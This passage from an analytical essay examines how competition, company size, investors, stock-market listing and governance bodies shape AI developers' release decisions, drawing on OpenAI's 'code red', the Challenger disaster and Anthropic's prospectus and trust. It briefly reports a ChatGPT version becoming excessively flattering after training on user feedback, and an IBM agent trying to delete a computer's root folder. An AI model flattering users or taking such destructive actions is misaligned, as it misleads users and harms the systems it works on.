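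Whether safety work changed is less clear. Journalists listed no safety projects among those postponed. OpenAI published safety results with GPT-5.2 and described its safeguards as largely the same as those for earlier GPT-5 models. It also delayed a planned "adult mode", which would allow erotic conversations, until it had improved its system for estimating users' ages. The most worrying change was in training. The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman called in his memo for "better use of user signals", which include whether people click to say they like a reply. OpenAI had already said that training on this kind of feedback helped make a version of ChatGPT excessively flattering in April 2025. It seems to have accepted more of this known risk to make its product more popular.

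OpenAI's code red fits both theories. OpenAI was the market leader, as General Motors had been, and reacted because it was doing worse than it expected. But much of its response looks like threat rigidity, since it set aside new ventures, moved decisions closer to the top and returned to the product it knew best. Postponing adverts and a health agent probably reduced release risk, at least for a while.

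Ordinary calculation also explains a lot. OpenAI stood to lose more from each week of delay once Gemini was stronger, so a developer with no interest in targets would have hurried too. The two explanations lead to different predictions. If targets drive the behaviour, the emergency should end when OpenAI's numbers recover, even if Google remains just as strong. This behavioural explanation would be weaker if OpenAI had kept up the emergency measures long after meeting its targets, if it had taken the same measures while comfortably ahead of them, or if internal records showed that it had fixed GPT-5.2's tests and release date before Gemini 3 appeared.

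Later events mildly favour the behavioural reading. Altman told CNBC in December that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's figures less than he had feared, and that he expected to end the code red in January. That month, OpenAI announced that it would begin testing adverts after all, even though Google had hardly become a weaker competitor in six weeks. However, Altman also said that OpenAI declared a code red once or twice a year, usually for six to eight weeks, so it may be little more than a way to get everyone to work on the same thing.

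### Is a slow company a careful one?

A manager's appetite for risk matters less if the organisation can't act on it. Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984) that customers, investors and courts prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for their decisions. Reliability requires stable routines, which make an organisation slow to change. Hannan and Freeman expected this structural inertia to increase with age and size. Part of the reason is that large companies need more managers. Audia, Sorenson and Hage, who studied the American footwear industry, note that companies with many plants add layers of staff to coordinate them, which can make it harder to adapt.

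Inertia can stop a release for reasons unrelated to danger, though from outside it looks a lot like caution. A proposal that needs six approvals can fail because nobody senior championed it or because the company's priorities changed while it was waiting. Chappidi and Singh list both among the reasons organisations drop AI systems. Inertia also doesn't help once a company has released something harmful, since the layers that slow down a launch can also slow down a withdrawal. And a determined chief executive can bypass it, as Google's did when the company shortened its AI reviews during its "code red".

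Routines can even make a company less careful over time. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how this happened before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design did not allow for any damage to them. Engineers found damage after the second flight, in 1981. They analysed it, decided the joint still had a safety margin, and classed a limited amount of damage as acceptable. When later flights came back with more damage, they analysed that and accepted it too. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

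The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers reversed the advice. Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed the rules, although many people concluded that they had knowingly risked astronauts' lives to keep to a schedule. The damaged rings had gone through one formal review after another, and each approval made the next one easier. Her account rests on a single disaster, which she studied knowing how it ended, but it draws on a very large archive of documents and interviews.

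A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The space shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. Even if each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would be a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. A large AI developer has usually released many more models than a startup, so its managers have a longer record of releases without a catastrophe and are more tempted to read too much into it.

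Relaxing a standard can also be sensible. OpenAI's early worries about GPT-2 turned out to be exaggerated, and treating every later text generator as equally alarming would have been unreasonable. Learning and normalisation are hard to tell apart while they are happening, but one way is to check whether the company stated in advance what result would make it stop, and whether it stopped when it got that result.

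### Dropping a weak product

The difficulty for small companies is that they may have nothing else to sell. In *Organizational Scope and Investment* (2004), Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein compared how young and mature drug companies handled 235 potential cancer drugs that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. The young, or "early stage", companies had not yet successfully developed a drug. All the companies were publicly traded.

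A drug first goes through small Phase I trials, mainly to test its safety, then larger Phase II trials, which begin to show whether it works. Young companies were more likely than mature ones to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II. But their drugs had much less promising results in Phase II, and were less likely to reach Phase III or win approval. The young companies seem to have pushed ahead with drugs that a mature company would have dropped.

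The pattern was stronger among young companies with a lot of cash, the opposite of what one would expect if they had been gambling to avoid bankruptcy. Guedj and Scharfstein argue that managers did not want to give up their only real prospect because their jobs depended on it, and cash let them carry on at their shareholders' expense. Managers at a mature company could drop one drug and work on another.

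Some of the gap may arise because young companies often license their best drugs to larger ones, which would leave them with weaker candidates to test on their own. But that wouldn't explain why they were so willing to advance weak candidates.

An AI startup with one model may be similarly reluctant to accept that the model isn't ready, however much money it has raised. Google can delay a chatbot and still sell advertising. As a startup adds products, it should find it easier to hold one back, unless they all run on the same model. An important difference from drug development is that a regulator must approve a cancer drug before it goes on sale, so pushing ahead with a weak one mainly wastes money and patients' time. In most countries, an AI developer decides for itself when its model is ready.

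### Who gets to stop a release?

In a large company, engineers with deadlines are often the first to notice a risk. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers at IBM who were building AI agents, which are systems that use tools and act with limited supervision. Each developer ranked five risks relevant to their own product and explained their ranking.

Developers prioritized risks that threatened the product's success. Fourteen mentioned the quality of the agent's work, 13 whether people would use it, 12 failures in live use, and 11 compliance with regulations. Broader harms, such as lost jobs, got less attention. One developer gave a low rank to the risk of exploiting users' trust in the agent because it was much further down the product's roadmap. This is very close to Cyert and March's description of firms attending to goals one at a time.

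Twenty-two of the 35 said that safety work meant more engineering, and 12 said that it could make the agent less useful. Fifteen described risks that they thought were someone else's responsibility, often because another team had built the component. One developer said regulatory worries were "not really my concern". These attitudes existed even though IBM had an AI ethics board at the time.

Since everyone interviewed worked for one very large company, the study can't show whether startups are different. A ten-person startup has fewer teams to pass a problem to, but it probably also has less time to fix it. The study also covered business products rather than frontier models. However, some developers gave high priority to risks that nobody yet knew how to fix, such as leaks of confidential data, so they were not just picking the easy ones.

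A company can respond to these influences on its managers by adding formal review. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), analysed what happens when a project needs several people's approval. Suppose one reviewer approves 90% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones. If a second, equally accurate reviewer judges each model independently and both must approve it, the company releases 9% of the dangerous models instead of 30%, and 81% of the safe ones instead of 90%.

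If the second reviewer only reads the first one's summary and agrees with it, the company still releases 30% of the dangerous models, but later. NASA had many layers of review, but they largely relied on the same engineers' analysis of the same rings. By contrast, in the IBM interviews, a cybersecurity team caught one developer's agent trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which contains everything else on the machine. Those reviewers had a different job from the people who built the agent, and knew what to look for.

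Independent reviewers achieve little if executives can ignore them or if they are afraid to object. The Associated Press reported that three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said they feared the way the company communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and that OpenAI denied dismissing them for speaking out. If a growing developer hires hundreds of reviewers and publishes an elaborate approval process, but none of the reviewers can stop a launch that the chief executive wants, the process will mostly just slow its releases.

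## What do investors and a stock-market listing change?

A chief executive who can overrule the company's reviewers still answers to its owners. As an AI developer grows, its founders and early venture funds share ownership with large corporate partners and, after a stock-market listing, with the public. In theory, owners usually want a company to take more risk than its managers want. There is weaker evidence, from studies of other industries, that public ownership leads companies to neglect the kinds of safety that shareholders can't see. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, too recently to know whether the listing will have this effect there.

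### Why owners and managers disagree about risk

Shareholders in a limited company can lose only what they paid for their shares, however much the company owes. Michael Jensen and William Meckling explained in *Theory of the Firm* (1976) how this can make owners favour gambles that lose money on average.

Suppose an AI developer owes $900 million to lenders and suppliers. If it tests its new model for longer, the company will be worth $1 billion before it pays them, which leaves $100 million for shareholders. If it releases the model now, it has an even chance of being worth $1.5 billion or $300 million, an average of only $900 million. But shareholders would get $600 million if the release succeeded and nothing if it failed, an average of $300 million, so they want to release. Economists call this risk-shifting, since shareholders gain from the riskier choice while the creditors' average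 payment falls from $900 million to $600 million.

In Jensen and Meckling's model, lenders expect owners to be tempted to take more risk once they have borrowed, so they charge more interest or write restrictions into the loan, and the owners bear the cost. A hospital attacked with an AI model can't protect itself this way, because it never agreed to deal with the developer and had no chance to set terms.

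Young AI developers have mostly raised money by selling shares rather than borrowing, but venture funds have their own reason to like risk, because a few investments produce most of their returns. *In Praise of Failure* (2016), by the technology analyst Benedict Evans, gives figures from Horsley Bridge, which invests in such funds. Of more than 7,000 investments between 1985 and 2014, about half lost money. Around 6% returned at least ten times their cost, and those produced about 60% of total returns.

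Suppose each of 30 startups can wait and be worth $2 billion, or release early and have a 10% chance of being worth $30 billion and a 90% chance of being worth nothing. Releasing early is worth $3 billion on average. A fund with equal stakes in all 30 has a 96% chance of at least one success, so it would like them all to release early. A founder has only one startup and would probably take the $2 billion. (The fund should be more careful if one company's disaster could bring down the others, for instance by provoking a ban.)

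Hired managers also have most of their income and reputation tied to one company. Yakov Amihud and Baruch Lev argued in *Risk Reduction as a Managerial Motive for Conglomerate Mergers* (1981) that managers therefore buy unrelated businesses to make their own jobs safer, even though shareholders could spread their risk more cheaply by buying shares in both companies. They found more of these mergers at large American companies with no dominant shareholder to restrain the managers. Peter Lane, Albert Cannella and Michael Lubatkin re-examined the evidence in 1998 and found little support for the theory. Todd Gormley and David Matsa ran a better test in *Playing It Safe?* (2016). When American states made hostile takeovers harder, managers who had less to fear from shareholders made more acquisitions that reduced their company's risk.

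A manager who wants a safe career may still release a risky model on time, since managers can lose their jobs for falling behind a rival as surely as for a failed launch. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed in 1990 that managers who worry about their reputations may copy each other, because a mistake looks less foolish when everyone has made it. By this reasoning, the safest time to release a model is shortly after a competitor has released a similar one. Companies also pay managers partly in shares and options to make them think more like owners. An option's value rises with the share price but can't fall below zero, which encourages managers to take risks.

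### From venture funds to the public

Investors' appetite for risk should fall as a company becomes more valuable, whether or not it lists. A fund that backs a developer at a valuation of $100 million can hope to make a thousand times its money. Someone who buys shares in a company worth $1.7 trillion can still lose everything but cannot expect a similar gain, since even a tenfold rise would make the company worth about half of America's annual output.

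Public shareholders also tend to own shares in many companies. A pension fund with shares in an AI developer probably has shares in banks and hospital chains too, so it would bear some of the damage if criminals used the developer's model to attack them. It should therefore want more caution than a venture fund does. But each shareholder has very little influence, and so may feel little responsibility. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that this leads listed companies into an "amoral drift", in which they make choices that few of their shareholders would make personally.

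A venture fund often has a seat on the board and can ask how pre-release tests went. Most public shareholders see only what the company publishes, such as sales and profits. Managers who want to impress them can spend less on preventing rare disasters, and profits will look better for years. But a listing might make a company more patient, because money from selling shares never has to be repaid. A developer that has raised enough to last several years doesn't need to impress investors until its next funding round.

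### Pollution, injuries and coal mines

The best-known comparison of how listed and private companies affect outsiders is about pollution. Shive and Forster (2019), in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, matched American companies' accounts to government records of greenhouse gas emissions from 2007 to 2016. After adjusting for industry, state, size, debt and other differences, they found that independent private companies emitted 33% less than public ones. Among the largest emitters, the gap was 72%. The Environmental Protection Agency was also less likely to penalize independent private companies.

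These figures show an association, and they depend on the adjustments. Before adjustment, the independent companies emitted more per dollar of revenue than the public ones. Shive and Forster found similar results when they matched each private company to a public one of similar size in the same industry, but the companies may still have differed in unmeasured ways. Many of the private energy companies were cooperatives owned by their customers, which have little in common with an AI startup.

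Shive and Forster found no clear difference between public companies and private companies backed by investment funds, which resemble AI developers more closely than other private companies do. The fund-backed companies made up only about 2% of the sample, so the study could have missed a real difference. But if the result is right, a company may change most when it first takes money from investors who want to sell at a profit, and less when it lists on a stock market. Anthropic and OpenAI first took such money years ago.

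Only listed companies face pressure to meet stock analysts' published profit forecasts, and their share prices can fall sharply if they miss by even a cent. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that companies that met or only just beat their forecasts had an injury rate about 12% higher than others. About one worker in 24 was injured at these companies, compared with one in 27 elsewhere, according to OHS Insider. The extra injuries coincided with cuts in discretionary spending and higher output per worker, as one would expect if managers had skimped on training and hurried people to meet the forecast.

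This is also an association. A sudden rush of orders could both lift profits just past the forecast and cause more accidents, even if managers weren't trying to meet analysts' forecasts. However, the pattern was weaker where injuries cost the company more, such as in states with expensive workers' compensation and at companies with many government contracts, which they could lose over a poor safety record. That fits the theory that managers neglect safety when someone else bears the cost. The study included no private companies, so it can't show the overall effect of listing.

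Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, studied workplaces whose parent companies left the stock market when private equity funds bought them between 1997 and 2007. They followed each workplace from four years before the purchase to four years after, and compared it with up to five workplaces of similar size in the same industry. Injuries per employee fell by 11% to 15% relative to the comparison group, starting in the second year. Government inspectors also found fewer violations, so the drop probably wasn't just due to less reporting of injuries.

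This design is stronger because injury rates in the two groups had moved together before the buyouts. It identifies the effect of a buyout if nothing else would have driven the rates apart afterwards. But a buyout changes many things at once. It usually adds debt, and the executives Cohn and colleagues interviewed mentioned closer monitoring and a return to the company's core business. Injuries fell more at companies that many analysts had followed and whose shareholders traded often, which suggests that escaping short-term pressure helped, though Cohn and colleagues call that explanation speculative.

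The closest evidence on what happens when a private business becomes public comes from coal mines. Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that safety got worse at American mines under public ownership, mainly at those where productivity rose most. According to their summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, safety violations increased sharply after a listed company bought a mine or the mine's owner went public. The increase was concentrated in hazards that rarely lead to an accident, where shareholders would find missing precautions hardest to observe. The effect was also stronger where the previous owner had close ties to the local community. However, listed companies may have chosen mines that they already planned to work harder, in which case those plans could explain the decline in safety as much as the change in ownership does.

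Stock-market scrutiny can also protect people. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that companies with more analysts following them had fewer injuries, especially where internal oversight was weak, and that their managers talked about safety more often on calls with investors. This is hard to reconcile with Cohn and colleagues' finding about analysts. Perhaps analysts improve safety when they ask about it and worsen it when they set a target that managers can barely reach.

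Neglected safety work is harder to notice at an AI developer than at any of these businesses. A mine's owner hears about injuries within days and inspectors count the mine's violations, but an AI developer could skip tests for a rare catastrophe and have nothing go wrong for a decade. If listed companies neglect what shareholders can't see, the problem should be worse in AI than in coal, but no one has measured whether it is.

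### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first publish a prospectus describing its business and the risks to investors. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November at $83 a share and raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that the shares closed that day at just over $97, which made the company worth roughly $1.7 trillion. By 6 December, Anthropic had been public for less than three weeks, but it had been preparing to list for months, so any effect on its decisions may have begun before the listing.

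Anthropic tells investors that it may sacrifice sales for safety. Before each release, a specialist team studies whether the model could help cyberattackers, and the company then decides case by case whether to delay it, limit who can use it or withhold it from general use (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). Its directors can legally forgo some profit because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which requires them to balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The founders hold just over half of the ordinary votes, so disappointed shareholders can do little except sell their shares.

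Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thinks Anthropic wants to sound like a normal company, so it mentions the danger only briefly and plays down how much it would give up to avoid it. His reading is also that Anthropic is unwilling to slow down unless the whole industry does. A prospectus is a poor guide to a company's real intentions, since lawyers write much of it to prevent lawsuits. But if Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic expected investors to dislike an expensive delay.

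Investors have a practical reason to dislike it. Anthropic has promised to spend $900.9 billion, mostly on computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That total comes from a 10 November amendment to the prospectus, an early version of which listed $895.4 billion. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic may have to pay for some of this capacity even if it doesn't use it.

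Anthropic has committed to spending billions on compute, but its customers have promised it much less. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of its $16.28 billion in sales in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic is trying to move them to multi-year contracts with minimum spending. It told investors that to meet its commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

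### What would a 90-day delay cost?

Sharma suggests that a developer's finance chief should calculate what a 90-day delay would cost before the board approves a launch. This can be roughly estimated for Anthropic, which had sales of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose, using invented percentages, that over the next 90 days a new model would raise sales by 20%, and that without it rivals would take 10% of existing sales. In the first half of the year, the computing needed to serve customers cost about 15 cents per dollar of sales.

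| | If Anthropic pays only for computing it uses | If it pays for the computing anyway |
|---|---|---|
| New sales missed | $3.4 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Existing sales lost | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Computing costs saved | $0.8 billion | None |
| Cost of the delay | $4.3 billion | $5.1 billion |

The $70.7 billion of commitments comes to about $17.4 billion per 90 days if Anthropic pays it evenly. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it releases the model, so it isn't a cost of the delay. The commitments raise the cost of waiting only because they prevent Anthropic from cutting its spending on computing it no longer needs, which adds $0.8 billion here. That figure overstates the loss, since Anthropic could use the idle chips for research or for testing the model.

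Anthropic could easily survive such a delay. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the listing, enough to pay 22 months of these commitments with no sales, though not its salaries and other bills as well. The pressure comes later, because the company expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030, an average of about $117 billion a year after the first 12 months. Its third-quarter sales were equivalent to $68 billion a year, so although it could survive losing a quarter's growth, it would be in serious trouble if it stopped growing for long.

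The answer therefore depends mostly on whether lost customers come back. If they do, the delay costs Anthropic $5.1 billion, or 0.3% of its value. Under the rule for when waiting pays, Anthropic should wait if that cuts the chance of a failure that would destroy the company by more than 0.3 percentage points. If the delay instead permanently reduced its expected profits by 3%, shareholders would lose $51 billion, and waiting would have to cut the chance of such a failure by more than 3 points. A private company would face the same choice, but executives of a listed company would see its market value fall by $51 billion within hours of announcing the delay.

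Fixed commitments can make a richer company less able to delay a release. A startup with $2 billion in cash that spends $50 million a month could last more than three years without selling anything. A developer with $60 billion that owes $5 billion a month could last only one year. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that injuries at American companies rose when debt increased or less cash came in than usual, and fell when more cash came in. Computing commitments, like loans, have to be paid on time. If Anthropic ever struggled to pay, its shareholders would be in the position that Jensen and Meckling described, with much to gain from a risky release and little to lose.

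There are reasons to think Anthropic would avoid bankruptcy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans for a scenario near the bottom tenth of its growth forecasts, so that it can pay its suppliers even if demand is lower than expected. Amazon and Google, two of its largest suppliers, might also be lenient, because both own shares in Anthropic and would lose money by bankrupting it. But Google also competes with Anthropic, as does another large supplier, the AI division of SpaceX. If Anthropic delayed a model, both companies would keep collecting its payments while selling their own models to its customers.

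### SpaceX and OpenAI

Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, took over his AI developer, xAI, before listing on the stock market in June 2026, when it raised $75 billion. Its investors bought shares in a single company that sells rocket launches, satellite internet and xAI's chatbot, Grok. SpaceX could delay a new version of Grok and still earn money from satellites, just as Google could delay a model and still earn money from adverts. Anthropic sells little except access to its models, so a delay or a model that fails badly hurts it more. SpaceX also has government contracts, and Caskey and Ozel's study found a weaker link between profit targets and injuries at companies with such contracts. However, the American government seems unlikely to stop buying rocket launches because of something a chatbot did.

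OpenAI is still private. On 8 June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the American regulator, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). Three weeks later, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that it might wait for a higher valuation. By the beginning of December, it expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had raised about $11 billion of the $20 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones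 IPO* (2026).

A private company can thus be under more pressure from investors than a public one. Anthropic has already raised its money, while OpenAI still has to persuade investors, and an impressive new model would help. However, OpenAI shelved a model over safety in the same month it was seeking $30 billion. Investors may punish a scandal in the middle of a funding round more than a delay.

### Do disclosure and lawsuits make a company careful?

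A listed company has to tell investors about important problems, and they can sue if it misleads them. In March 2018, Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Google did not disclose this, and its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that the risks to its business had not materially changed. When the Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw that October, Alphabet's shares fell and investors sued. A federal appeals court let the main claims proceed in 2021, and Alphabet settled in 2024 for $350 million.

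An AI developer in the same position would be wise to tell investors about a dangerous flaw it had already found, instead of describing such flaws as a future possibility. Executives who expect to disclose a problem have more reason to prevent it. But $350 million was only about nine hours' revenue for Alphabet. Also, investors can sue only over what the company told them, and a developer that releases a dangerous model and is honest about the danger has not deceived them.

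Shareholders can also sue directors for poor oversight. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people in 2015, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a case against its board to proceed because the directors allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. In 2021 Boeing's directors settled a similar case over two plane crashes for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Anthropic is a Delaware company, so its board has the same duty. Private companies such as Blue Bell have it too, but listing gives Anthropic many more shareholders who might sue. The duty is fairly easy to meet, since directors have to make an honest effort to monitor the most important risks, and Anthropic's board already has a safety committee.

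Warning investors about a risk doesn't force a company to act on it. Anthropic has told investors that its assessments *may* lead it to delay a model, so releasing a risky model on schedule wouldn't contradict that statement. Such warnings also partly protect the company, because people who bought shares after reading about a danger will find it harder to complain if it happens. A safety framework is a stronger commitment, since California law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

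Legal risk might even make developers less open. Chakravorti (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic warns its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation". A company worried about this might tell the public less about what its tests found.

Chakravorti objects mainly that the prospectus covers harm to other people only as a possible cost to Anthropic. For example, he says it doesn't mention workers losing their skills by relying too much on AI. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document about the risks to everyone else, and points out that Delaware already requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people they affect. Such a document would be useful to regulators and victims' lawyers, but shareholders would have a financial reason to act on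 it only where regulators or lawyers could make Anthropic pay.

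## Can a charter, trust or foundation preserve caution?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given some control to people who do not answer to investors. This helps a cautious executive resist shareholders, but it is much less clear whether it can restrain an executive who wants to take a risk. These people are publicly known to have removed a chief executive only once, at OpenAI in November 2023, and they agreed to reinstate him after five days.

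### What Delaware law requires

Both companies are Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. In Anthropic's charter, that benefit is developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity.

The law does not set how much weight each interest should get. Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that directors could give profit a third of the weight or only a fifth. No court has given them guidance. A decision is lawful if the directors were informed, had no personal stake in it, and chose something that a person of sound judgement could approve. A board would probably pass this test easily whether it accepted a 90-day delay costing $5.1 billion, as in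 the earlier estimate for Anthropic, or released the same model on time.

Directors of ordinary companies also have a lot of freedom, because courts rarely second-guess honest business decisions. Public benefit status matters most when the sacrifice is large and obvious. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty by refusing, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. But Gadinis (2026) writes in a set of teaching slides that the legal form "never guarantees the choice".

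Only shareholders can sue directors for getting the balance wrong. A hospital attacked with one of Anthropic's models could sue for damages, but it couldn't sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit. Shareholders need 2% of the shares to sue at a private company, but $2 million worth is enough at a listed one. When Anthropic was worth $1.7 trillion, a 2% stake would have cost $34 billion, about 17,000 times the $2 million needed now that it is listed. A campaign group could now buy enough shares to challenge a reckless release, but it would probably lose because the standard for directors is so lenient.

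### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to make the company's directors use their discretion well. Its five trustees serve one-year terms, choose their own successors and have no financial stake in the company. Their main power is to elect and remove directors.

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it gave its seven co-founders a single special share with just over half of the ordinary votes. Its prospectus describes five classes of share.

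| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote per share |
| N | Business partners | Almost none |
| F | The co-founders, through a company they own | 50.1% of votes on ordinary shareholder matters |
| T | The trust | Elects the trust's directors, but has no other general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few specified matters |

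Only classes A and N carry a financial interest. The founders therefore keep their 50.1% however many of their ordinary shares they sell.

Anthropic's board has seven seats, of which the trust elects three and shareholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. Ortutay reports that the trust nominates the seventh director, but that nobody can appoint or remove this director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Anthropic says that the trust elects a majority of the board, which is true only if one counts the seventh director.

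Shareholders can go to court if the trustees break the trust agreement, but few will ever qualify. According to Sharma, an investor or group must hold 10% of the relevant voting power for a continuous year before suing and keep it until the case ends. A stake that size would cost roughly $100 billion at the share price on the first day of trading. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement, but it is supposed to govern them or balance them against each other. A large investor might sue trustees who cost it money, but would have little reason to sue them for allowing a profitable but dangerous release.

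Shareholders can also overrule the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's legal designers and published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Zach Stein-Perlman objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the required majority was secret and that a few investors, such as Amazon and Google, might reach it easily. The new share classes seem to have moved this power towards insiders. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them, and that the trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left.

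### If Anthropic's chief executive wants to release a model

If Dario Amodei wants to release a model that Anthropic's safety staff think is too dangerous, the staff can say so in their risk report, but he and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

A release needs the trust's approval if the case for it relies heavily on the risks of rivals' models. Otherwise, the trustees have to work through the board, which can overrule or dismiss Amodei. The trustees could ask their three directors to vote against the release, and replace any who refused. If the founders' three directors voted for it, the seventh director would decide, and the trustees could not replace that person without the founders' consent.

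Replacing directors also takes time, whereas Amodei can release a model in a day. The trust could still help get the model withdrawn, since Anthropic runs its models on servers it controls, but some harm might already have happened.

The trust has sometimes had less influence than its rights allowed. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the forum user loops (2026), one of the trust's four board seats was vacant in October 2026. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, was one of the first trustees but has since left. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, joined recently, and Anthropic emphasised how he had handled the 2008 financial crisis. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for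 AI safety. Bernanke may be very good at staying calm under pressure, but he will depend on others to tell him whether a model is dangerous.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to work for humanity without needing to make money. It had no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors. By 2019 they had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing they wanted, so they set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. OpenAI warned them to think of an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

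The profit cap was very high. Microsoft eventually committed up to $13 billion, so a cap of 100 times that amount would have been $1.3 trillion and would have mattered only if OpenAI had become one of the most valuable companies in the world. The nonprofit also dropped from its mission statement the phrase about being unconstrained by financial return.

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman, the chief executive and a fellow director. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Their reasons seem to have included personal conflicts and concern that he was turning research into products too quickly. According to Fried and Reiter, they had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. The board had complete legal control, but it had no chance to stop OpenAI's most important release because nobody had told it about the plan.

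Microsoft heard about Altman's dismissal minutes before the public did. It and other investors pressed for his return, and on 19 November Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues. The next day, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped dismiss Altman, signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board resigned. When an executive told the board that it could not have a duty to let the company die, one director replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. On 22 November the board reinstated Altman, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him left.

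The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and neither Microsoft nor the employees had a legal right to reverse the decision. The directors gave way because they would otherwise have controlled a company with hardly any staff. Fried and Reiter argue that the directors also damaged their own cause, since Sutskever and other safety-minded researchers eventually left. However, the board did little to explain itself, so the episode doesn't show what would have happened if the board had presented good evidence of danger and stopped one release instead of dismissing a popular chief executive.

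### What the attorneys general required

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. One reason was that SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made new funding conditional on removing the profit cap. But to end the nonprofit's control, OpenAI needed approval from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states. In May 2025, after talks with them, OpenAI decided to leave the nonprofit in control.

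OpenAI completed a different restructuring in October 2025. It removed the profit cap and gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, 26% of the new company. Microsoft received 27%, and employees and other investors received 47%. The foundation appoints every director. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any year with a two-thirds vote, but the foundation chooses the replacements.

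The attorneys general also set conditions on safety.

- On safety and security matters, directors must consider only the company's mission and may not consider shareholders' profits.
- The foundation keeps a Safety and Security Committee, whose chair may not sit on the company's board.
- The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's published risk thresholds.
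- Most of the company's directors must be independent of its management.

If OpenAI breaks these conditions, the attorneys general can intervene.

On paper, this committee can stop a release much more directly than Anthropic's trust can. OpenAI has this safeguard because it began as a charity and state officials would not let it drop all of its obligations as it grew, rather than because it designed the safeguard for a large company.

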